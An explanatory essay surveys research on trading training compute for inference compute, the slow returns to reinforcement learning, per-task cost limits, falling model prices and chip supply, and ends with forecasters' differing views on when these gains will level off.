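*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how much extra inference compute a model needs to match one with more training. The estimates were based on five techniques, including repeated sampling, search and step-by-step reasoning, and the tradeoff depended on the task.

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute (orders of magnitude) | Training compute saved (orders of magnitude) |
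|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 1 to 2 | about 1 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 2 to 3 | about 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |

This study, one source of the rule of thumb in Ord's Forethought essay, dates from the GPT-4 era, before reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the rate in the last row only in programming and formal mathematics. They expected a typical technique to save about one order of magnitude before its gains ran out, and combinations to save at most two or three, because techniques that work in similar ways add little to each other.

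Their experiment with the board game Hex shows that search can replace training only up to a point. They tested AlphaGo Zero-style programs, varying both the training and the amount of search before each move. For weak players, 1.6 orders of magnitude more search made up for 1 order less training. For players near perfect play, 1.1 orders more search made up for 1.6 orders less training. At perfect play, neither could make up for less of the other.

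The formula fitted to the Hex results adds an S-shaped function of training compute to an S-shaped function of search. In this formula, more training raises the whole scaling curve, but the curve still flattens at the same amount of search. Language models can behave differently, because some kinds of training teach them to make use of longer reasoning.

### A check on newer models

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The ban would work poorly if developers could make up for the missing training with inference, so the exchange rate between the two matters to MIRI. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested whether they could, using public benchmark results. It was a project for a MIRI fellowship and does not necessarily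 reflect the institute's views.

Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. To score 70% on GPQA's science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. That is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1 to 2.

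Token counts are only a proxy for compute, however. Under the standard recipe for pre-training, a model's size grows roughly with the square root of its training compute, so a model with ten times the training compute would be about 3.2 times larger and would use about 3.2 times as much compute per token. On that assumption, the 14-fold difference in tokens is only a 4.5-fold difference in compute, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Many companies depart from the recipe, so this correction is rough, but it suggests that replacing training with inference may take less compute than the token counts imply.

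The data have other weaknesses. Each curve joins results from different models, developers rarely disclose training compute, and a newer model may beat an older one trained with the same compute because its developer used better methods. Ruiloba Portilla himself calls scarce data the main limitation.

He also compared models by the half-year of their release. In every period, the average score stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. The number of tokens needed to reach the top score generally grew over time, with a long-context benchmark as the main exception. The slopes showed no consistent trend. These results are consistent with plateaus that move outward but don't disappear. However, his data exclude repeated sampling, which can keep raising coverage after a single answer has stopped improving.

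OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day and trained the larger one with about nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher at every reasoning effort. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it also gained about five times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools in conversation, the smaller model gained more. These estimates use two effort settings per model, so the size of the differences is uncertain, but more training may increase the gains from extra tokens mainly on harder tasks.

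### Training a model for many attempts

The exchange rate also depends on whether developers plan for heavy inference from the start. The standard recipe, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, uses about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. This minimises prediction error for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how best to train a model that users will sample repeatedly. A smaller model is weaker on each attempt, but the same inference compute allows more attempts. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations per token, so a budget of C operations per token of answer length allows C/(2N) samples.

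Fitting the formulas to 106 small models showed that the best choice was a much smaller model with far more training text. In one comparison at equal training and inference budgets, a model with 37 million parameters got 57.9% on simple reasoning questions, while a model with 901 million got 18.4%. The smaller model had about 27 attempts per question and roughly 3,000 training tokens per parameter, and the larger one had only one attempt.

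The comparison assumes a perfect verifier, because it counts the 27 attempts as a success if any one of them is right. All the models had under a billion parameters and the tasks were easy, so the result may not carry over to the hardest work. Ruiloba Portilla cites research suggesting that models below a certain size cannot learn rare and complex tasks, however much text they are trained on. Still, today's scaling curves may understate what the same total compute could do on tasks whose answers can be checked, because developers had other uses in mind when they chose the sizes of the models behind those curves.

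### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning more directly changes how long a model can usefully reason. In October 2025, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* attributed most of Sonnet 3.7's improvement over its presumed base model to longer answers. The table gives the split in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) |
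|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 |

The extra 28 points on MATH level 5 came with reasoning up to 30 times longer, which made each answer up to 30 times as expensive.

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to divide the credit about equally between training and inference. They treated Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning switched off as a measure of training alone. Even then, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of what they credited to training came from longer answers. Ord's split is more convincing because his method adjusts for length, but both analyses depend on a guess about which model Anthropic started from.

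Reasoning training took little compute for what it achieved. Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models performed as well as a conventional model would with about ten times as much pre-training compute, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. They thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their conventional counterparts. But about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and creative writing was among the weaker areas.

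The 30-fold increase in useful reasoning length matters more for headroom than the split does. It moved the plateau outward by about 1.5 orders of magnitude in a single generation. Ord left open whether another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would have a similar effect, because outsiders can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from everything else that changes between public models.

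### The 10,000-fold estimate

Later that month, Ord (2025) argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that raising scores through reinforcement learning takes far more compute than raising them through inference. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, each showing accuracy on the AIME over a hundredfold range of compute, one for reinforcement learning and the other for inference. A later chart covers the training of o1 and o3 together.

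| OpenAI chart | Increase in compute | Change in score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100 times | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The slope for reinforcement learning is about half the slope for inference, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference therefore takes roughly a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Taken literally, the scores in the table imply that going from 20% to 80% would need about 4,000 times as much reinforcement learning at the o1 slope and about 7,000 times as much at the combined slope.

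Ord also compared model generations. In OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens after about ten times as much reinforcement learning, as his rule predicts. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks. The GPT-5 result is weaker evidence for the rule because OpenAI had not disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, and Ord inferred a tenfold increase from the drop in tokens. Any other improvements between these models would make reinforcement learning look more effective than it was.

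The slope may be shallow partly because attempts grow longer during training. As DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained, its responses became longer, and each training step used more compute. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If each tenfold increase in steps brought the same gain, this alone would halve the slope on a logarithmic compute axis. Developers could then improve the slope by controlling the length of attempts, although that might also limit how long the model learns to reason.

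By Ord's rule, matching the gain from one GPT generation would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last, and Ord treated that step as equivalent to 1,000 times more inference. The result depends heavily on this exchange rate between training and inference. With the corrected GPQA figure of 1.2 orders of magnitude of tokens per order of magnitude of training, the same calculation gives about 63,000 times, which would still be far out of reach for a company that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

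Until reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, scaling it up adds relatively little to the total. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute increases total training compute by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total 5.5 times. Ord expected that, after GPT-5, there was room for one more tenfold increase that added little to the total. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, his November version of the argument, allowed for an increase of 10 or 100 times.

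His comparison works only where both training and inference can raise the score. If a model cannot solve a problem at any practical inference budget, more inference cannot substitute for the training that would make it solvable. The charts show AIME scores between roughly 20% and 90%, a range in which extra inference still helps, so they give little information about how well reinforcement learning raises the ceiling.

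### Thin data and better methods

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts much of this, including that extra inference is often more efficient than extra reinforcement learning on tasks a model can already solve with enough compute. Reinforcement learning also makes new tasks possible, largely by letting the model work productively for longer, so users still pay for long runs. But Epoch AI expects the cost of any given level of capability to fall quickly, and doubts that the 10,000-fold figure is reliable.

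One objection is that the estimate comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November paper partly answers this with a version of the o1 chart that marks relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range. The small number of points remains a problem, as does the lack of comparable curves from other leading companies. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that few studies of scaling laws for reinforcement learning exist.

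Epoch AI also thinks that reinforcement learning methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of training costs. As an example of a better method, Epoch AI cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), whose recipe had more than twice the slope of a widely used method from DeepSeek. Doubling the slope would overturn Ord's conclusion, because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would then improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. But the experiments used far less compute than o3, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which method its curves should be compared with.

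Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on their study, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers. They found that a model's success rate R on new problems follows an S-shaped curve in training compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of the gain at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely predicted its results up to 100,000.

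Reinforcement learning with a fixed model and fixed training problems therefore also plateaus. If the leading companies' methods behave the same way, Ord's straight lines are the middle of an S-curve, as he says himself, and the returns would eventually fall below what his rule implies.

Developers can raise the ceiling by changing something other than compute. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model had a substantially higher ceiling. Other adjustments, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Their runs repeatedly used the same set of about 53,000 problems, whereas a leading company can add new problems and new kinds of task.

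Better pre-training also helps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's prediction error after pre-training strongly predicts its performance after reinforcement learning, and that the relationship becomes more regular with more compute. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering pre-training error also improved the results of Cursor's coding model after reinforcement learning. Developers who have used up the easy gains from reinforcement learning can therefore raise the ceiling by improving pre-training, but they have to pay for the additional pre-training.

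### Has reinforcement learning caught up?

How long the compute used for reinforcement learning can keep growing rapidly depends on how small it was to begin with. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that it would reach the scale of the largest training runs soon, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then slow from about tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year, the growth rate of total training compute. Progress in reasoning models might slow too.

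The forecast started from OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. For the absolute scale, Epoch AI relied mainly on DeepSeek-R1, whose reinforcement learning it estimated took about 6 × 10²³ operations. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶, about 170 times as much. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would reach that scale in about nine months.

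The starting point for this growth was uncertain. Epoch AI put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at about 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for the closely related R1-Zero. Two other reasoning models that performed well used less than 1% and less than 0.01%, though both also learned from reasoning that stronger models had written. Epoch AI warned that a shortage of suitable problems or the cost of research could stop the growth earlier.

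The first sign of convergence came within two months, when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with a chart that, as Ord reads it, shows about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In November Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were close. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that the leading companies were focusing on scaling reinforcement learning and that this was producing major gains.

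In February 2026, Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model, and that this later stage of training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. Cursor is not one of the companies whose largest runs Epoch AI was describing. The forecast therefore looks right for at least two developers and plausible for the largest ones, which have not published figures that would settle it.

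Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a plan with SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, to train a significantly larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute. This fits the second half of the forecast. Once reinforcement learning uses most of the training compute, a developer has to raise the total to do much more of it.

If reinforcement learning compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, compared with the four months between o1 and o3. By Ord's rule, a year of this growth improves performance only as much as doubling the reasoning tokens. If better methods have doubled the slope, as Epoch AI's example suggests they could, it improves performance as much as quadrupling them. Either gain would be useful but much smaller than the 30-fold extension of reasoning in Sonnet 3.7.

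Even fourfold growth may be hard to sustain. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a developer whose computing power grows faster than that needs a rising share of the supply. Efficiency could make up some of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a 4.6-fold rise in the capacity to run agents over a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on practice problems, so faster inference should also reduce the computing power that training needs.

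The expected slowdown in progress is harder to judge. Several models that AISI found improving even at large budgets came out after Grok 4, so plateaus were still moving outward in early 2026. But those models also had newer pre-training, data and methods, and their developers have not said how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

### Training on the results of long inference

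Developers can also use inference to produce training data. A model uses a lot of compute on each problem, the developer keeps the answers that pass a check, and the next model learns to produce them with less compute. Ruiloba Portilla compares this to AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned from the moves its own search found. Each round of training gives the search a better starting point.

Training a model on solutions found through repeated attempts could move the plateau outward without a much bigger training run. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. A thousand attempts will find at least one solution 63% of the time, and a successor trained on such solutions might succeed once in 10. With a thousand attempts, the successor could then solve problems that were previously out of reach.

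Ruiloba Portilla considers the evidence for such a loop circumstantial. Models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the Chinchilla recipe, which makes it cheaper to generate large amounts of reasoning. But smaller models are also cheaper to offer to customers, so the trend would exist without the loop. Public data do not show whether companies run one.

The quality of the check limits this loop, as it does reinforcement learning, because wrong answers that pass the check become training data. It should therefore work best in formal mathematics and worst on open-ended work such as research plans.

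## How much more compute can a single task be given?

Training can move the point where a scaling curve flattens, but the compute needed to reach that point still costs money. Noam Brown gives a simple upper bound on how much spending per query could grow. A ChatGPT query without reasoning costs about a cent, and some answers are worth millions of dollars. Going from one cent to $1 million is an increase of eight orders of magnitude.

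AI developers have already used part of that range. In 2026 Brown estimated that a typical safety test costs under $100 and that a determined state would spend $10 million, a gap of five orders of magnitude. The gap is smaller when measured from the most expensive recent tests.

| Starting point | Cost | Upper bound | Orders of magnitude between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT query without reasoning | $0.01 | $1 million | 8 |
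| Typical safety test | $100 | $10 million | 5 |
| One attempt at an Erdős problem in Epoch AI's benchmark | $300 | $10 million | 4.5 |
| One run by the research agents of Kirgis and colleagues | $3,000 | $10 million | 3.5 |

The table shows what buyers might pay, which could be far more than the cost of the compute that still improves the answer. Waiting time also limits how they can spend the money. Epoch AI estimates that $300, the reported daily allowance of some Apple engineers, buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It assumes that an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, and that most of the tokens it reads are billed at the lower cached price. At that rate, $10 million buys about 167 billion output tokens. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 53 years to produce them.

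The same agent could use only about $190,000 of compute in a year of nonstop work. Reaching $10 million in that time, another 1.7 orders of magnitude, would therefore require faster chips, parallel attempts or teams of agents. It would be much easier to spend $10 million usefully on a proof in Lean, which a program can check, than on a research plan.

### The cost of hiring a person

For most work, the limit is what a person would charge to do the same task. If an engineer would charge $1,400, a buyer has little reason to spend $10,000 on an AI model, even if the result is worth $1 million. Speed or secrecy might justify the extra cost. For Brown's examples, a new life-saving drug and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the limit is the value of the answer, because nobody can hire a person who is sure to deliver them.

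AISI's cybersecurity results give a rough idea of how close models are to this limit. Epoch AI's assumptions imply a price of about $2.30 per million total tokens. The next table combines that price with an assumed $100 an hour for the human expert.

| Token budget | Time horizon at 80% success | Cost of the tokens | Cost of the expert | Tokens as a share of the expert's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
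| 2.5 million | about 2 hours | $6 | $200 | 3% |
| 50 million | about 14 hours | $115 | $1,400 | 8% |

On a 14-hour task, token spending could rise about 12-fold (1.1 orders of magnitude) before it matched the cost of the expert. This estimate is crude because AISI's models have different prices, agents that reuse more of their cache cost less, and the table leaves out the cost of checking the work and of the one run in five that fails. Still, it suggests that ordinary work allows far less extra spending per task than Brown's examples do.

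### Larger tasks and more compute for the same task

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that people often confuse two reasons the cost of running models has risen. Models now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Models may also cost more relative to a person doing the same task. He uses "inference scaling" only for this second kind of increase.

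Compute per task can rise because tasks get longer or because the model's cost rises as a fraction of a person's, and only the second source of growth can run out. Suppose a model costs 5% as much as a person on both a one-hour task and a 100-hour task. Compute is about a hundred times higher on the longer task, and it could rise another hundredfold in the same way without changing the model's cost relative to a person's. If the model's cost on the one-hour task instead rises from 5% to 100% of the person's, compute rises by 1.3 orders of magnitude, and a second such rise would make the model more expensive than the person.

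Greenblatt illustrates this with charts of time horizon against budget, with both axes logarithmic. A person's line is straight, because doubling the budget doubles the length of task they can complete. He expects a model's line to start parallel to the person's, then bend as tasks approach the limit of the model's abilities and extra compute helps less. A better model's line is shifted somewhat toward lower cost and stays straight for longer. His data are invented, so the charts explain the idea but aren't evidence for it.

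Where answers are easy to check, he expects a long intermediate stretch with worse returns, in which doubling the time horizon might take eight times as much compute. Compute would then grow with the cube of task length, and the model's cost as a fraction of a person's would grow with the square. A model that started at 1% of a person's cost could handle tasks ten times longer, using 1,000 times the compute, before it cost as much as the person.

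In AISI's comparison of the cheapest successful runs, tasks that took people ten times longer used five to ten times as many tokens, so the fraction of human cost stayed level or fell, roughly as in the straight part of the line. The time horizons in the table above look more like the bend, because 20 times as many tokens extended them only sevenfold, and the fraction rose from 3% to 8%.

If the curve kept bending in the same way, the token budget could grow about 1,000-fold, on tasks about 100 times longer, before the tokens cost as much as the expert. Those tasks would take a person around 1,400 hours, far longer than any AISI has tested, and the curve might flatten well before that length. The calculation still shows why the distinction matters, because at the same prices the budget for a 14-hour task could grow only about tenfold.

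Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. He says the gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad is a likely exception, because some of the key advances probably involved using much more compute productively, relative to human cost.

### Are agents getting more expensive per hour of work?

Ord is more worried about cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he observes that people extrapolate METR's time horizons to tasks of a day, a week or a year without asking what the agents cost to run. Over seven years of METR's data, the models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Developers have also made huge efficiency gains, but Ord considers it plausible that the cost of the best performance has still grown exponentially.

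Agents' costs can grow exponentially without making them less competitive, as long as their time horizons grow at least as fast. If agents complete tasks three times longer each year at three times the cost, they still do an hour's worth of human work for the same price. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's post suggests comparing the doubling times of inference costs and time horizons, which would resolve much of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Ord.

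Time horizons are becoming harder to measure. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Without longer tasks, evaluators cannot tell whether the newest agents' costs are growing faster than their time horizons.

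Failed runs add to the cost of long tasks. *Agent economics*, a rough calculation from February 2026 that its author has since revised, combines Ord's half-life model with inference prices. Suppose an agent with a half-life of h hours attempts a task of T hours, at a cost of c dollars per hour of human work. On average it needs 2^(T/h) attempts to succeed, so each success costs

c × T × 2^(T/h)

A person who charges w dollars an hour costs w × T for a task of T hours, so the agent is cheaper only when T is below h × log₂(w/c). With a half-life h of one hour and a price c 100 times lower than the person's, the limit is 6.6 hours. Another tenfold price cut raises the limit only to 10 hours, while doubling the half-life doubles it. The post concludes that price cuts alone cannot meaningfully move the limit and that reliability is what matters.

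That conclusion depends on the assumption of a constant failure rate, which Ord has since abandoned. With the falling rate that other researchers fitted to METR's data (k = 0.6), the same formula gives limits of about 23 and 46 hours, so a tenfold price cut doubles the length of task worth giving to an agent. The formula also assumes that the agent starts over after each failure and that identifying the successful attempt is free. Long tasks would cost less than it predicts if the agent could resume from saved files, and more if checking its work were expensive.

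The value of a task may also grow faster than its length. A comment in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* questions the assumption that a task twice as long is worth twice as much, as it would be at a fixed hourly wage. If longer tasks are worth disproportionately more, buyers could accept costs that rise faster than time horizons. This helps mainly where people are scarce or slow, because elsewhere buyers could hire a person if the AI cost more.

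### Falling prices

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord is that high costs do not last. In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Ord's analysis covers only models that were the best available at their release, so it does not show this decline.

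*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reported that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen at about the same rate, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from using more expensive models. So last year's performance can get cheaper while the best performance available costs more.

A newer estimate, from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), is higher. It tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score at each date, and finds that the price has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA's science questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached that score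 for $0.0004, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese report on the study by Pplware.

GPQA is a favourable example. Costs fell 39% to 43% a quarter on games and 50% to 52% on mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by an average of 66% a quarter, slowing to 32% after two years. Over a full year, those rates would cut costs about 75-fold and 5-fold. The first company to reach a new level may charge extra until competitors catch up, though the study did not test this explanation.

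These figures probably overstate the savings on real work. Developers may train models specifically for well-known benchmarks, and few customers switch to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears.

### Why the price decline can't be added to the budget

The price of reaching a given score can fall because each unit of compute costs less or because the model needs less compute. Only a lower price per unit lets a company buy more compute with the same money. If a company raises its spending per task tenfold in a year when the price of a given score falls 13-fold, it gets 130 times more compute per task only if the whole fall came from cheaper compute.

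The number of tokens needed for a task and their total cost can change by very different amounts, as an example from Epoch AI shows. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, 8.6 times fewer, but the cost fell only about threefold. Each token therefore cost nearly three times as much, so a budget ten times larger than April's would have bought only about 3.5 times as many tokens.

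Needing fewer tokens is still a gain, because it shifts the scaling curve to the left. Comparing a new model with an old one at the same budget already captures that gain. Anyone who adds the whole price decline to the growth in budgets and also credits the new model with a better curve counts it twice.

The savings also may not lead to better performance. The cheapest model that reaches an old score is often a small one trained to imitate a larger model. Epoch AI warns that such models tend to be more brittle, and that below some size a model probably can't have strong general abilities as an agent. Even if the savings go toward more tokens from the small model, its performance could plateau well below what the larger model can reach.

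Falling prices allow a task to be given more compute before a model costs more than a person. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, a task on which a model now costs as much as a person would cost about 8% as much a year later. At the frontier, however, buyers pay the price of the newest models, and spending on those models is rising. Hindustan Times cites separate Epoch AI research finding that the cost of training frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

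### How much the chips can supply

Even if every customer were willing to pay more, there might not be enough chips to give every task more compute. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than the chips' raw computing power. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute for every task would take about 18 months if the number of tasks stayed the same and the chips were equally busy.

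*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, describes in more detail the hardware model behind the estimate. The model compares all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026, and gives a 90% range of 4.2- to 5.1-fold growth. It assumes that each request reuses 262,000 tokens of cached context and processes about 1,000 new ones. Memory therefore matters as much as arithmetic, which favours Nvidia's recent chips. In a test with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the speed the method predicted.

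The growth will probably slow. Under this method, the GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, but Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, has only 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. Epoch AI separately projected in May that growth would be 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size.

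The number of tasks will also change. The next table shows how long a tenfold increase in compute per task would take at different rates of supply growth, if the number of tasks stays constant and if it doubles every year.

| Yearly growth in supply | Constant number of tasks | Number of tasks doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold (agent capacity, 2025 to 2026) | 18 months | 33 months |
| 3.4-fold (Epoch AI's projection in May) | 23 months | 52 months |
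| 2.6-fold (raw computing power) | 29 months | 105 months |

Demand could easily grow faster than that. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processed, and the total across all providers, had been growing about tenfold a year. Those counts don't separate longer tasks from more tasks, or small models from large ones. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, Elliot Stewart reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. Chips used to run more agents can't also be used to let each agent think longer.

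Epoch AI expects that when demand exceeds supply, prices for tokens from large models will rise and customers with less valuable tasks will move to smaller models. It notes that Anthropic has already cut usage limits at busy times.

A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The leading companies can outpace the total only until they have taken most of the remaining compute.

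Supply is a much weaker limit on a few very expensive runs. At Epoch AI's prices, $10 million buys about 4.3 trillion total tokens. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the world's providers process about 5 billion tokens a second, and at that rate 4.3 trillion tokens would take them under 15 minutes.

The budgets of the leading companies suggest the same. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a $10 million run would equal about two hours of spending, and a hundred such runs would equal about a tenth of the quarter's total.

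Some users inside AI companies are already increasing their use faster than everyone else. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That pace means tenfold growth in a little over three months, about five times faster than the chip supply grew in its best recent year. A small group can sustain this for a while because it still uses a small share of the chips, but the same growth across all of a company's customers would exhaust the supply within months.

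## When do forecasters expect the gains to level off, and why do they disagree?

Toby Ord expects progress from every form of compute scaling, including inference, to slow appreciably from 2027. Noam Brown wrote in June 2026 that the plateau is very far off and may disappear. Neither names a token budget at which the gains would stop, and their forecasts are partly about different things.

### The projections

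The first doubts about how far inference could scale came soon after OpenAI announced o1 and o3. Enthusiasts described inference as a new scaling law that would take over from training as the source of gains. Sceptics answered that, because companies pay for inference on every use, inference compute would not grow by as many orders of magnitude as training compute had. They expected companies to spend heavily only on problems hard enough to justify it.

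In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (January 2025), Ord made a similar argument and estimated that it would be about five years before an AI system could match o3's best score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at the price a person would charge.

Later that year, Ord (2025) wrote in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, that gains often plateau after inference compute has risen by a few orders of magnitude. He took this from Villalobos and Atkinson's study, which predates reasoning models. He added that companies were already finding ways to use far more compute before performance levelled off. Someone could also apply a very large increase, such as 100,000-fold, to a few important tasks.

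Answering readers' questions in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, Ord said he expected a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+" (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He thought compute scaling, by which he means adding more chips to get more useful capabilities, was running out of steam for pre-training and would soon do so for reinforcement learning and inference. Overall, he expected scaling to boost AI progress perhaps half as much as it has since 2020, but he clarified that he was not predicting the speed of progress at any particular date.

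The timing depends largely on reinforcement learning, whose growth Epoch AI had also expected to slow once it caught up with the largest training runs. Ord thought companies could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that. By his rule, this 100-fold increase gives the same gain as a tenfold increase in inference, or about 30 percentage points on OpenAI's o1 chart. That large remaining gain helps explain why he did not expect much slowing in 2026.

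Epoch AI replied that month that the cost burden would be temporary, because the price of a given capability falls quickly. Its reply also suggests that returns to inference may be better than Ord's figures imply, since he mostly counted longer reasoning and left out methods such as picking the best of several attempts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects each model's returns to level off, with better models reaching that point at longer tasks.

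Brown's essay is the most optimistic. He thinks each new model moves the plateau further out. He works for OpenAI, which sells inference, but the company presumably also has fuller scaling curves than it publishes, as Ord himself noted.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models when AI will automate coding and AI research, partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. One of its forecasters used a median doubling time of 5.5 months, judging that a large majority of recent gains did not come from inference scaling. If half of the growth had come from spending more on inference relative to human cost, the doubling time would lengthen to 11 months once that spending stopped rising. The group's definition of an automated coder includes efficiency, so a system that could do the work only at enormous cost would not count.

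| Forecaster and date | What the forecast covers | Stated limit | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, early 2025 | Growth in inference compute per task | Fewer orders of magnitude than training | Companies pay for inference on every use |
| Ord for Forethought, January 2025 | Price of o3's 88% on ARC-AGI-1 | Human cost in about 5 years | Costs fall about fourfold a year |
| Ord for GovAI, October 2025 | Gains from extra inference | Often flat after a few orders of magnitude, but research can move the plateau | Older studies of the training–inference trade-off still apply |
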